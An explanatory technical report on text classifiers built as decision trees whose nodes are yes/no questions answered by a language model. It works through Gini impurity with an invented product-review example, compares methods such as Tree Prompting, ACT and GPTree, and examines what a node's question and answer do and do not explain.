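# Reading decision trees whose nodes are yes/no questions answered by a language model

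## What the classifier is and what a reader can learn from a node

A decision tree is a classifier that assigns an input to a category through a series of tests, where the result of each test determines the next. Researchers have learned such trees from data for decades, mostly from tables of numbers and categories. In a recent variant for text, every test is a yes/no question in plain language, such as "Does the patient mention coughing up blood?", and a large language model reads the text and answers. *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses trees whose nodes are prompts to a language model, and in *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) a language model also writes the questions. Each prediction comes with a short list of questions and answers, so a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis can go down the list and dispute an answer. Grari and colleagues call this contestability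 and name it as one of their aims.

How much such a list explains depends on what a reader can learn from a single node, which depends on how the classifier works.

### Nodes, splits and leaves

Every input starts at the root of the tree. The root and every other internal node each hold a test, and each result of a test leads down a branch to another node or to a leaf, an end point that holds a prediction. Magerman's *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* describes a decision tree as a sequence of questions in which the earlier answers determine the next question. Its example is a program that labels the words of a sentence as nouns, verbs and so on. The first question is what the word is. If it is "the", no more questions are needed, because "the" is always a determiner. If it is "bear", the next question is about the label of the previous word, and if that word is a determiner,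 "bear" is very probably a noun.

A learning algorithm builds the tree from the top down, using training examples labeled with the correct class. It starts at the root with all the examples, tries several candidate tests, and keeps the one that best separates the classes. That test divides the examples into groups, and this division is called a split. The algorithm repeats this process on each group until the group contains only one class, the group is too small, or the tree reaches a maximum depth. A leaf predicts the majority class of the training examples that reached it.

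The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it picks each test for its immediate effect and never revises it. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to trees in a widely used Python library, attributes this to the difficulty of finding the best possible tree, an NP-complete problem for which exact search becomes impractical as the problem grows. The guide also warns that a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree, and that a tree that grows too deep overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of its training examples. So the test at a node is the best of the candidates the algorithm tried on these examples at that point, and the finished tree doesn't show which others scored almost as well.

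### A language model at the node

In a classical decision tree, the test at each node compares a number with a threshold or checks a category. The trees in this report use a yes/no question instead, called the *node question*. The *answerer* is the language model that answers this question for a given input. The *question writer* is the person or language model that proposes the questions. If it is a model, it need not be the same one as the answerer.

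A language model produces text, or probabilities for the next piece of text, so the program also needs a rule, called the *verbalizer*, that turns this output into a yes or a no. Morris and colleagues describe a simple verbalizer that checks whether "Yes" or "No" has the higher probability. Some models do not expose their probabilities, so the verbalizer looks for the matching word in their output instead.

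The rest of the method is unchanged. To test a candidate question during training, the program asks the answerer the question once for each example at the node, splits the examples by their yes or no answers, and scores the split.

### An example tree

The following tree is an invented example. A shop has 1,000 product reviews, 500 from customers who returned the product and 500 from customers who kept it, and wants to predict from a review's text whether the customer returned the product. The brackets at each point in the tree give the number of reviews that reach it, first from customers who returned the product and then from those who kept it.

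```
Q1  Does the review say the product is broken?       [500, 500]
 |
 |-- yes: Q2  Does it say a replacement was sent?    [320,  80]
 |         |-- yes: leaf, predicts KEPT              [ 20,  60]
 |         |-- no:  leaf, predicts RETURNED          [300,  20]
 |
 |-- no:  Q3  Does it say the size is wrong?         [180, 420]
           |-- yes: leaf, predicts RETURNED          [130,  20]
           |-- no:  leaf, predicts KEPT              [ 50, 400]
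```

For example, a review might read, "Lid arrived cracked and the kettle leaks. Wrote to the seller twice, no reply." The program sends the review and Q1 to the answerer. The answer is yes, so the review moves on to Q2. The answer to Q2 is no, which takes the review to a leaf where 300 of the 320 training reviews came from returns. The prediction is "returned", and the share of returns at the leaf, 94%, can serve as a rough probability. The *path* of this review consists of two questions and their answers. The program never asks Q3 about this review, so the path contains no information about size.

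The four leaves correctly classify 60, 300, 130 and 400 of the training reviews, a total of 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. Q1 alone would classify 740 correctly, by predicting "returned" after a yes and "kept" after a no. Q2 adds 40 more correct predictions and Q3 adds 110.

### Scoring a question

The algorithm chooses between candidate questions by scoring how well each one separates the classes. A common measure is *Gini impurity*, which is one minus the sum of the squared class proportions in a group. It equals the chance that two examples drawn at random from the group (putting the first one back) belong to different classes. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes.

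The impurity at the root is 0.5. Of the 400 reviews that Q1 sends to the yes side, 80% are returns, so the impurity there is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. Of the 600 reviews on the no side, 30% are returns, so the impurity there is 0.42. The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.38. The *impurity reduction* of Q1 is 0.5 − 0.38 = 0.12, and the algorithm selects the candidate question with the largest reduction.

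For a node with two equally large classes there is a shortcut. Let *a* be the share of one class that gets a yes and *b* the share of the other. The yes side then contributes ab/(a + b) to the weighted impurity and the no side contributes (1 − a)(1 − b)/(2 − a − b). Subtracting both from 0.5 and simplifying gives

reduction = (a − b)² / (2(a + b)(2 − a − b)).

For Q1, a is 320/500 = 0.64 and b is 80/500 = 0.16. The numerator is 0.48² = 0.2304, the denominator is 2 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.92, and the result is 0.12, as before.

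The reduction is zero when both classes get a yes equally often, and its maximum is 0.5, when one class always gets a yes and the other never does. Swapping yes and no doesn't change it, so "Is the product intact?" would do as well as Q1 if the answerer reversed every answer. For a given gap between a and b, the reduction is larger when only one class ever gets a yes than when both rates are near the middle of the range. If 48% of returns and 0% of keeps got a yes, the gap would be the same as for Q1, but the reduction would rise to 0.158.

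Below the root the classes are rarely balanced, so the impurity has to be calculated from the class proportions. Q2 lowers the impurity from 0.32 to 0.169. One of its two groups, the 80 reviews that mention a replacement, is more mixed than the group it came from, with an impurity of 0.375. The split is still good because the other 320 reviews are much purer.

Q3 takes its group from 0.42 to 0.206, a bigger reduction than either of the other two questions achieves, but it would have made a poor root. If it got a yes for 150 returns and 25 keeps over all 1,000 reviews, a would be 0.30, b would be 0.05, and the reduction would be only 0.054, because the returns of broken products would be among the noes. Once Q1 has separated out most of those returns, Q3, which asks about size, splits the remaining reviews very well. How useful a question is therefore depends on the questions above it, so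 its place in the tree is not a simple ranking of its importance.

The score is calculated only from the counts of yes and no answers in each class, not from the wording of the question or whether the answers are true.

### Tests on words and tests on columns

Text classifiers used decision trees long before language models could answer questions. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* describes trees in which each node holds a single term and the branches test that term's weight in the document, in most cases just whether it occurs. Sebastiani counted such trees among the classifiers that people can interpret, unlike probabilistic methods. Anyone can repeat an individual test with a search function, but the reason for the test can be harder to understand. When Grari and colleagues trained word-based trees on patient descriptions and on emails, some of the nodes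 tested for words like "our" and "any". A reader can verify that an email contains "our" without knowing why that should make it spam. Single-word tests also miss negation, so a test for "broken" treats "not broken" as a hit.

A second related method uses a language model only to design the tree. Knauer, Koddenbrock and colleagues (2024), in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, give a model the column names of a table and ask for a complete tree, with an example whose first node reads "petal width (cm) <= 0.80". Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, have the model write separate rules such as "age ≥ 20", then arrange them using Gini impurity on a few labelled examples. In *Talking Trees*, by Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025), a model builds and edits the tree step by step with software tools. All these trees make predictions by testing table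 entries, without calling a language model. *GPTree*, by Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues (2024), is an in-between case in which some nodes run Python code on the columns and others use a language model's answer.

The label of a node such as "age ≥ 20" is the test itself, so anybody who has the row of the table can redo the test and must get the same result. When the label is a question such as "Does the review say the product is broken?", it is an instruction to the language model, and the test is whatever the model does in response. Readers can understand these questions at once, and the questions can cover things that no column records and no single word captures, but the reader has to trust that the test matches its label.

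### Three claims a reader may take from a node

Suppose the shop's program shows the prediction "returned" for the kettle review and, as the first line of the explanation, "Does the review say the product is broken? Yes." A reader could take any of the following from that line:

- The prediction depended on this answer.
- The review says the product is broken.
- The answerer said yes because the review says the product is broken.

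The tree's construction guarantees that the prediction depended on the answer to Q1, in the sense that the answer decided the route. The program read the yes and took the branch to Q2; with a no it would have gone to Q3. This would hold even if the answerer had tossed a coin. But a different answer would not necessarily have changed the predicted class. For the kettle review it probably would have, since a no at Q1 and another no at Q3 lead to "kept". A review that complains of a broken zip and a wrong size, but doesn't mention a replacement, ends at "returned" whichever way Q1 is answered.

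Whether the review says the product is broken is a fact about the review, and the line on the screen is only evidence for it. The claim is true if the answer is right. An *answer error* is a yes or no that differs from the answer a careful human reader would give to the same question, and Grari and colleagues themselves warn that hallucinations and inconsistencies remain possible in their trees. The same caution applies to the counts. Q1 got a yes for 80 reviews by customers who kept the product. Some of these customers may have repaired the thing or put up with the damage. Others may have written that a *previous* kettle broke, and the answerer got it wrong. The number 80 is the same in either case, because the tree counts answers. To say that "64% of returned products had a review about breakage" is to assume that the answers are correct, and the tree offers no support for that assumption.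 (There is also the plain matter that Q1 asks about the review. A customer may call a product broken that merely needed charging.)

The claim about the answerer's reason goes further still, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right. An answerer that relies heavily on tone might tend to answer yes to Q1 whenever a review is angry. Given a furious review of a shattered vase, it would answer yes because of the anger, and the answer would be correct because the review does say the product is broken. The path would look the same if the answerer had relied on the word "shattered" instead. Training doesn't rule out reliance on tone either, because the score depends only on a and b. If anger separates returns from keeps as well as breakage does, the question gets the same reduction. Relying on tone and relying on content lead to different answers only when the two disagree, as in a calm note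 about a cracked lid or a rant about late delivery of an undamaged vase. If the shop's data contain few such reviews, even a high rate of correct answers is little evidence of the reason behind them.

scikit-learn calls decision trees white-box models, because simple logic explains every condition in them, and contrasts them with neural networks, whose results are harder to interpret. A question tree contains both. The route from node to node is open to inspection, while a neural network produces the answer at each node. Descriptions of the method sometimes run the two together. According to Grari and colleagues, the tree structure "aligns the model's internal reasoning with its observable decision process". For the order of the questions and the use of the answers that is fair, since the program enforces both. For what happens inside the answerer between reading a review and producing a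 yes, it would need evidence of another sort. Their experiments measured accuracy, the length of questions and paths, and the overlap between the symptoms in the tree and those in medical sources, and none of these measurements bears on why the answerer said yes to a particular patient's description.

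## How the questions are chosen and which ones come out readable

The impurity score ranks candidate questions but doesn't generate them. In a table of numbers, every combination of a column and a threshold gives a candidate. For text such as a product review, the possible yes/no questions are endless, so someone or something has to write the candidates. Some researchers write a pool of questions before training and let the tree-learning algorithm pick from it. Others have a language model write new questions at each node for the examples that reach it. The choice of method affects accuracy and cost, and largely determines whether a person can understand the finished tree.

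### Choosing from a fixed pool

With a fixed pool of questions, the answerer can give all the answers needed for training before the tree is built. Suppose the shop with 1,000 reviews has a pool of 40 questions. The program puts every question to the answerer for every review and stores the 40,000 answers in a table, with a row for each review and a column for each question. CART, the classic tree-learning algorithm, can then build the tree as usual, with each column as a candidate test. For a new review, the answerer only has to answer the questions on that review's path, of which there are two in the example tree.

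Morris and colleagues built Tree Prompting in this way, with up to 40 prompts. With Llama 2 7B answering, a tree made an average of 6.6 calls to the model per text. Over 13 datasets, Tree Prompting classified 84.8% of texts correctly, compared with 73.1% for a single prompt containing worked examples.

In the main version of Tree Prompting, the columns of the table come from labeled examples instead of questions. Each prompt is a random handful of training texts with their labels, followed by the text to classify. For the shop, one prompt might list a review of a leaking kettle marked "returned" and a review of a comfortable chair marked "kept", then the new review with its label left blank. The node splits on the label the model fills in, and other nodes use different reviews. Morris and colleagues call this version challenging to interpret. Its nodes don't name any property of the text,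 so a reader learns only that the model guessed "returned" after seeing these particular reviews.

The choice of verbalizer also matters. Morris and colleagues tried one that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and another that compares those of the class names, such as "positive" and "negative". A third compares all the model's output probabilities with those for a set of labeled examples and takes the label of the nearest one. It can use far more examples, but each node then depends on several prompts, which the researchers admit can make the tree harder to interpret.

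To get readable nodes, they replaced the random examples with instructions that people had written for each task, plus paraphrases by GPT-3.5. In a tree for sorting tweets by emotion, the root asks whether the emotion is love, and a node further down asks about anger. With GPT-2 Small, an outdated model from 2019, trees built from instructions scored 86.6 on average over four sentiment datasets, against 73.4 for trees built from examples. An appendix labels the same values as ROC AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so they are probably not percentages of correct predictions. The readable prompts therefore also scored better, at least with a very weak model, but people had to write new ones for every dataset.

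Trees built from examples averaged 72.4 with "yes" and "no" as the verbalizer and 73.4 with class names, but the differences on individual datasets were larger. "Yes" and "no" scored 79.4 on short film reviews, where class names scored 73.4, and 64.4 on financial news, where class names scored 74.2. Two trees with the same prompts but different verbalizers are therefore different classifiers, and a printed tree is incomplete without its verbalizer.

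Readable instructions for a sentiment dataset are usually questions about the sentiment itself, which is what the tree is supposed to predict. If every node is a slight rewording of "Is this review positive?", the path is easy to read but explains very little, because it only collects answers to different wordings of the same question. A node like "Does the review say the product is broken?" is more useful because it is about something other than the class.

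Morris and colleagues also tried a third source of prompts that doesn't use a fixed pool. At each node they ran iPrompt, an algorithm in which a language model proposes prompts and the program ranks them by how well they explain the data. For one tree on film reviews, GPT-4 wrote the prompts and the much smaller GPT-J answered them. Generating prompts at each node means they can suit the examples that reach it, but it requires a full search every time.

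### Pools written by a model

A language model can also write the pool of questions. In *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction*, Urrutia, Buc and Barriere (2023) had ChatGPT write it from a few training texts. Their two tasks were to find incoherent answers by fourth graders to open-ended mathematics questions and to decide which scientific abstracts belong in a review of research on agroecology and climate change.

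For each task, the researchers gave ChatGPT 21 training texts and asked for five basic yes/no questions per text that would help with the task. They sorted the resulting hundred or so questions, many of them near-duplicates, into groups by hand and rewrote each group as one general question. This left 10 questions for the pupils' answers and 13 for the abstracts. It is one of the few points in these methods where a person edits the questions' wording before training.

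ChatGPT then answered the questions for a tenth of the training texts, and the researchers used its answers to train a small BERT-type model with about a thousandth as many parameters. The small model takes a text and a question together and judges whether the text supports a yes, so it can answer questions that were not in its training data. This let the researchers enlarge the pools to 66 and 109 questions by adding paraphrases, questions from experts and the original unmerged questions. Finally, a search algorithm discarded questions that were seldom useful in trial decision trees.

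For each question, the tree receives two numbers, the model's confidence in yes and its confidence in no, so a node can test whether the confidence in yes exceeds some threshold. Such a test is harder for a person to check than a plain yes. Someone who reads an abstract can say whether it discusses farming practices, but not whether a small neural network's confidence that it does should be 70% or 80%.

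Trees built from the questions alone did not perform very well. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the tree could test | Incoherent answers | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned questions | 56 | 62 |
| Patterns designed by experts | 74 | 65 |
| Questions and expert patterns | 78 | 68 |
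| Words and word sequences | 15 | 65 |

The best ChatGPT prompts scored 62 and 63 on the two tasks, and a BERT model that read the raw text scored 67 and 68. The combined tree beat BERT on the pupils' answers and matched it on the abstracts. But much of the combined tree's performance came from the experts' patterns, and on the abstracts a tree that tested only words did better than one that tested only questions. Urrutia and colleagues suggest that the small model's performance may have limited how well the questions worked.

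The combination also makes the trees somewhat harder to read. The tree for abstracts starts with a sensible question about whether the abstract addresses the relationship between agroecological practices and climate change, but a node further down tests whether the text contains the letters "convent". A reader has to guess that this catches words like "conventional", and perhaps that abstracts comparing new farming methods with conventional ones tend to be relevant.

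More recently, researchers have written question pools without any classification task in mind. They aim to represent a text by its answers to a long list of yes/no questions, so that people can see why two texts count as similar. Benara and colleagues (2024) prompted a model with examples from the task. Sun and colleagues (2025) first grouped a large collection of texts by similarity and then asked for questions that tell the groups apart. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, extended this to several levels of detail. They divided about 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then split every cluster into five, three times in a row, to get about 5,000 small clusters.

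For every cluster, GPT-4o-mini received some texts from inside it and some from outside, including texts from the three nearest clusters. It wrote ten questions that should get a yes for the first group and a no for the second. The program then tried each question on ten fresh texts, five from inside the cluster and five from outside, and scored it:

quality = share of yes inside the cluster − share of yes outside it.

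This score is a − b from the impurity formula, with clusters in place of classes. With only five texts on each side, it moves in steps of 0.2, so it is a rough filter. When two questions were nearly the same, the program kept the one with the higher score. The remaining pools range from 213 general questions at the top level to 13,914 specific ones at the bottom. A language-inference model links each specific question to a more general one that it implies, so a reader can replace a question about flies with one about insects.

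Oda and colleagues' questions could fill the columns of a table like the shop's, although they don't build decision trees. When they compared equal numbers of questions and set a high bar for a yes, general questions tended to work better than specific ones, because the specific ones got a no for almost every text. A tree also gains little from a question that rarely gets a yes. If 1% of the returns and none of the keeps get a yes, the question reduces impurity at the shop's root by only 0.0025, however clear it is.

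A question that tells clusters apart isn't necessarily clear, either. In one example, the text was a short search query about what blood pressure is too low, and the model answered yes to "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?" A search query is not an article, so two careful readers could easily disagree about the answer.

### Writing a new question at each node

A fixed pool can run out. Once the shop has separated the reviews about broken products, the most useful next question may concern something that nobody thought to put in the pool. *ACT*, the method of Grari and colleagues, has no pool. A language model writes a question for the examples at the node, tries it, and revises it in the light of the mistakes. The steps are:

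1. The program starts with a neutral question, which asks whether the example belongs to the positive class. It doesn't tell the answerer what that class is.
2. The answerer gives a yes or no for every training example at the node, and the program computes the weighted impurity of the two groups.
3. In each group, the program separates the examples that went the right way from those that went the wrong way, counting yes as correct for the positive class and no as correct for the other. A language model reads up to 50 of each and describes what distinguishes them.
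4. A language model combines the question, the impurity and these descriptions into a written criticism. TextGrad, a tool for improving prompts through written feedback, turns the criticism into an editing instruction and then into a new question.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, usually 10 or 20 times, and keeps the question with the lowest impurity. It then starts again from the neutral question in each branch.

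Grari and colleagues deliberately made the first question useless because they wanted the questions to come from the training examples, not from what the model already knows about a subject such as tuberculosis. This also puts their method at a disadvantage in comparisons, since the competing prompts state the task and the class names.

They give a trace of the search on descriptions of patients who have either tuberculosis or allergic sinusitis:

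| Step | Question | Impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the example belong to the positive class? | 0.495 |
| 1 | Does it show "severe systemic symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss, or high fever"? | 0.470 |
| 2 | "Does this example show evidence of coughing up blood?" | 0.468 |

The feedback after step 0 was that patients with tuberculosis often had severe symptoms affecting the whole body, while those with sinusitis had milder, local ones, and that the question should ask about the severe symptoms. The feedback after step 1 was that the question was too broad and should ask only about coughing up blood.

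These are small improvements. If the trace comes from the root, where the two diseases are equally common and the impurity starts at 0.5, the last question reduces it by 0.032, about a quarter of the reduction from Q1 for the shop. By the formula for balanced classes, that could mean that 12% of the tuberculosis patients and none of the others got a yes, or that 63% of the tuberculosis patients and 37% of the others did. Because a rare but certain sign can reduce impurity as much as a common but unreliable one, a printed tree should give the counts at each node.

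The question at step 2 is much clearer to a reader than the one at step 1, although its impurity is only 0.002 lower. A yes at step 1 could refer to any of three symptoms, or to some other symptom the answerer considered severe, whereas a yes at step 2 refers to one thing that anyone can look for in the text. The program selects only for lower impurity, so it would have kept the vaguer question if that one had scored 0.002 lower instead.

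Readability comes instead from the instructions to the question writer. A new question must be clear and easy, have a yes or no answer, and differ significantly from the one before. It may not contain vague words such as "could" or "might", and it may use "and" or "or" at most twice. This last rule limits the connecting words but not the number of conditions, so the question at step 1 can list three symptoms with a single "or".

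Grari and colleagues also measured the length of the questions, which averaged 78 to 155 characters depending on the dataset and settings. They take this as a sign that the questions are easy to understand, but length is weak evidence for that. The neutral starting question has 87 characters, near the short end of the range, yet a reader learns nothing about the patient from it.

Question length is informative when considered together with the number of questions on a path. In depth-4 trees for tuberculosis, a prediction took about three questions of roughly 80 characters each. In the most accurate spam trees, the questions were about 120 characters long and the average path had only 1.14 questions, so most emails reached a leaf after a single question. Grari and colleagues observe that longer questions can combine several features in one query. Such a tree is accurate, but it hardly breaks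 the decision into steps, and most of the explanation is again hidden inside the language model that answers the questions.

### How accurate ACT's trees are

Grari and colleagues tested ACT on five datasets with four small language models. The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models, for the most accurate ACT settings they report. The prompt optimization column gives the better result from two methods that search for one good prompt, DSPy and standalone TextGrad. The word-based tree is CART applied to weighted word counts, and fine-tuned BERT is a neural network without readable steps.

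| Dataset | ACT | Prompt optimization | Word-based tree | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 72.8 | 65.1 | 78.8 | 90.3 |
| Spam | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.7 | 99.5 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 93.4 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 98.4 |
| Bank customers leaving | 65.2 | 54.1 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| Film reviews | 95.1 | 95.2 | 66.8 | 90.2 |

ACT beats prompt optimization on four of the five. The gain is largest for the bank customers, whose records the researchers converted from a table into short texts. General knowledge helps little there, and the model has to learn from the examples which customers left. ACT gains nothing on film reviews. These models can judge directly whether a review is favorable, and a plain prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning already got 94.1% without training. Splitting that judgment into smaller questions made the classifier easier to inspect but did not improve its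 results.

The tuberculosis result is more awkward, because Grari and colleagues use medical diagnosis as the example to introduce the method. A tree that only counts words was six points more accurate than the average ACT tree. One likely reason is that the patient descriptions repeat stock phrases such as "nasal congestion" and "loss of appetite", which a word test detects without error. With 1,994 training descriptions instead of 600, and a different mix of the two diseases, the word-based tree was still more accurate, at 85.5% compared with 81.4% for the best ACT tree.

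Results also varied widely among the four models included in the average. With GPT-4.1 mini, ACT reached 82.3% on the smaller tuberculosis dataset and beat the word-based tree, while the other three models stayed between 68% and 70%. In a separate comparison with identical settings, ACT's accuracy rose from 67.2% with GPT-4.1 nano to 76.2% with the mini version and 81.8% with the full GPT-4.1. The two prompt-optimization methods showed no such steady rise. All these models date from 2025 and are weak by current standards, so a tree trained today would probably do better. The experiment can't show why, because the same model writes the questions and answers them. A stronger model might ask about better symptoms, read the descriptions more reliably, or both. The distinction matters for interpreting the tree, since better questions would change what a reader can learn from it about the disease,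 while more reliable answers would make those conclusions more trustworthy.

### Rules at the worst leaf and questions in batches

*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) also grows a tree with a language model at each node, but the nodes hold rules instead of yes/no questions. A node's prompt describes how to tell the classes apart, for example two species of bird, and the model names a class. The text then follows the branch for that class, where another node may hold further rules and change the label. A bird labeled a cedar waxwing at the first node may be labeled another species at the second, whose rules come from examples that were also labeled cedar waxwings at the first.

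The LLM-Symbolic Programs method extends the current tree at the leaf that makes the most errors on a batch of training examples. A language model looks at samples of the examples that reach this leaf and summarizes rules that would classify them. It makes up to eight such proposals, and the method keeps the best four, each of which gives a new version of the tree. The four best versions overall go into the next round, and the search ends after at most four rounds. Keeping several versions makes the search less greedy than ordinary tree learning, where a bad first split is permanent.

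On nine text tasks, this method was about five percentage points more accurate on average than the best of four prompt-optimization methods. On seven image tasks, with creatures from a video game newer than the models' training data, it was about twenty points more accurate. On the hardest artificial task, picking the leaf by its number of errors gave 90% accuracy, compared with 71% for picking it at random. On two bird tasks, the difference between these two ways of picking was less than four points.

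Wang and colleagues argue that each node's instructions stay simple because they cover only part of the data. They also acknowledge that their search considers accuracy but not complexity, which can leave redundant parts in the tree. Even without redundancy, a block of rules is harder to dispute than one question. If a node lists wing color, bill shape and tail length and the model then names a species, the reader sees all the criteria but not which of them determined the answer.

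*GPTree* uses yes/no questions and writes them in batches. Its task is to predict which of 9,892 startup founders will have a company that raises, or is valued at, more than $500 million. GPT-4o-mini first reads the profiles of successful founders, 250 at a time, and summarizes what they have in common. Using that summary, it proposes up to three questions for each type of information in the profiles. The program tries them all, rejects any that leave too few founders on one side, and selects the one with the lowest weighted impurity, with no round of revision. Unlike ACT, which hides the task from the model, GPTree tells the model to imagine that it is a venture capital analyst. This encourages questions based on common beliefs about founders, although the program still chooses among them by how well they split the data.

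After training, an investor can edit the tree by collapsing a node or by giving the program written advice for rebuilding a branch, such as to consider whether the founder worked at a large technology company. No other method here gives a person as much influence over the finished questions. But the trees can have up to 18 levels, far more than ACT's, so an explanation could include 18 answers.

Accuracy is a poor guide to GPTree's performance. It was 87.6%, but only 9.9% of the founders succeeded, so predicting failure for everyone would have been right 90.1% of the time. Of the founders whom the tree predicted to succeed, 37.3% did, nearly four times the base rate, and the tree found 27.1% of all the successes. Expert editing raised the first figure to 40.8% and lowered the second to 23.4%. (The abstract gives a precision of 7.8%, which is the edited tree's figure rescaled to a population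 where 1.9% of founders succeed.)

A leaf in GPTree predicts success if the share of successful founders there passes a threshold, instead of using the usual majority vote. The researchers tune this threshold on separate data, and it is typically about 30%, so most of the founders at a leaf marked "successful" may have failed.

### What the selection rewards

These methods all keep a question or rule because it helps separate labeled groups. Tree Prompting, ACT and GPTree use impurity or a similar measure. LLM-Symbolic Programs counts classification errors, Urrutia and colleagues keep the questions that are useful in trial trees, and Oda and colleagues compare clusters.

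The program can therefore choose a question by luck, especially deep in the tree. Suppose 60 examples reach a node, half from each class, and the program tries 20 questions whose answers are unrelated to the class and to each other. The best of them will typically reduce the impurity by nearly 0.04, more than the question about coughing up blood did. With 600 examples the figure is about 0.004. So in a tree trained on 600 patients, a reduction of 0.03 is good evidence of a real difference near the root, but close to no evidence three levels down. *GPTree* lists as a limitation that different phrasings of similar questions can lead to different results, so a program that tries many phrasings may pick one for its accidental effect on a few examples.

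The other consequence is that none of these methods compares the language model's answers with a careful reader's before accepting a question. Urrutia and colleagues had an expert check answers for 100 examples, but to analyze the model afterwards, not to decide which questions to keep. In GPTree, experts edit the questions and the shape of the tree, not the answers.

This seems to have mattered in ACT's own trace. The question at step 1 asks about high fever, among other things. Yet the feedback on that step describes tuberculosis patients who got a no as having "high fever, muscle pain, fatigue, and systemic lesions". Either the answerer said no to patients with a high fever, or the model that wrote the feedback described them wrongly. That model mentioned neither possibility. It concluded that fever doesn't distinguish the two diseases well enough, and the next question left fever out.

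## Reading one prediction along its path

Joining a path's answers with "and" turns the path into a sentence. The kettle review in the example tree got a yes to Q1 and a no to Q2, so its path reads "the review says the product is broken, and it doesn't say a replacement was sent". Every review with these two answers gets the same prediction. This path and one other end at "returned", so the whole rule for that class joins their two sentences with "or". The tree predicts "returned" if the review says the product is broken and doesn't say a replacement was sent, or if it doesn't say the product is broken but says it was the wrong size. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (Lopes de Souza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2025) points out that any decision tree can be converted into a rule of this form in time proportional to the tree's size.

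A statement of reasons for the kettle review might run:

> The program predicts that the customer returned this product. The language model answered yes when asked whether the review says the product is broken, and no when asked whether it says a replacement was sent. Of the 320 training reviews with these two answers, 300 came from customers who returned the product. If the second answer had been yes, the program would have predicted that the customer kept the product.

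The statement attributes the answers to the language model because they may be false. It also avoids the word "because", which needs care. Among the training reviews, the share of returns rises from 50% at the root to 80% after the kettle review's first answer, yes, and to 94% after its second, no, so both answers count towards a return. On the path "not broken, wrong size", the share falls to 30% and then rises to 87%, so the first answer counts against a return and the second outweighs it. A fair summary of that path is "returned because the review says the size is wrong, although it doesn't say the product is broken".

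### What a yes or a no asserts

A no to Q2 means the review doesn't say a replacement was sent. The seller may have sent one that the customer never mentioned. The answer is also no whether the review complains that no replacement came or doesn't mention one at all. This difference matters a lot in medicine, where a patient who denies coughing up blood has told the doctor more than a patient who never brought it up. The tree puts both patients on the same branch unless another node distinguishes them.

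The no branch can be even broader. Grari and colleagues define the no group in ACT as everything outside the yes group, so a garbled output or a refusal to answer would count as a no.

Some questions are phrased negatively, such as "Is fever absent?", so a no answer means that the patient has a fever. Grari and colleagues say that ACT can produce such questions but rarely does so reliably, because its feedback treats yes as the right answer for the positive class.

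Compound questions make one of the two answers vague:

| Question | A yes means | A no means |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | at least one holds, without saying which | neither holds |
| A and B? | both hold | at least one fails, without saying which |

The broad question from ACT's search is an "or" question about coughing blood, weight loss and high fever. A yes fits seven of the eight combinations of those symptoms, and a patient who wants to overturn it has to rule out all three. A no is much more specific because it fits only the combination with none of them. ACT's limit of two connecting words also allows questions of the form "A and B or C", which are ambiguous in English. A patient with only C gets a yes if the question means "(A and B) or C", but a no if it means "A and (B or C)".

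The statement of reasons should therefore repeat the question in full. If the question lists fever among other things, "The patient had a high fever" is not a fair paraphrase of a yes.

### What the counts at the leaf add

Two leaves can predict the same class but differ in how far their predictions can be trusted. A leaf's counts show how mixed its training examples were and how many there were, while a percentage shows only the mix. If 18 of a leaf's 20 reviews are returns, the observed share is 90%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%. For the kettle's leaf, with 300 returns out of 320, the interval runs from 91% to 96%. Even a leaf with 20 returns and no keeps is compatible with a true share as low as 84%.

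These intervals are somewhat optimistic, because the algorithm chose its questions to make these leaves pure. To get an unbiased estimate, the shop can run labeled reviews that weren't used in training through the tree and count the labels in each leaf.

The counts also depend on the mix of classes in the training data. The shop trained on equal numbers of returns and keeps, but suppose only 10% of its products are returned. The kettle's leaf collects 60% of all returns and 4% of all keeps, so out of 1,000 ordinary reviews it would receive 60 returns and 36 keeps. The share of returns there would be 63%, compared with 94% in the training data. The leaf for "not broken, wrong size" would receive 26 returns and 36 keeps, so most of the customers it labels "returned" would have kept the product.

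This matters in practice for ACT, whose main experiments mostly use balanced samples. About 21% of the customers in the full set of bank records left, compared with half in the balanced sample. If 60% of the sampled customers in a leaf left, the equivalent figure at the original rate is about 28%. A leaf's percentage needs this correction before it can be presented as a person's risk.

### Which answer would change the prediction

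Someone who contests a decision needs to know which answer is worth disputing. For the example tree, the possibilities fit in a small table:

| Answers on the path | Prediction | If only the first answer changed | If only the last answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken, no replacement mentioned | Returned | Kept, unless the size is wrong | Kept |
| Broken, replacement mentioned | Kept | Kept, unless the size is wrong | Returned |
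| Not broken, wrong size | Returned | Returned, unless the review mentions a replacement | Kept |
| Not broken, size not wrong | Kept | Returned, unless the review mentions a replacement | Returned |

A customer whose review ended at "not broken, wrong size" might object that the review did say the product was broken. Even if the customer is right, the prediction changes only if the review also mentions a replacement. Reversing the answer about size would change the prediction directly.

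Changing the last answer leads straight to the neighboring leaf, so it requires no new answers. Changing an earlier answer leads to a part of the tree that the original path didn't reach, where the program has to ask the answerer new questions. For a path of four questions, trying each change in turn takes at most 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 extra answers, which is few enough to do this for every contested prediction.

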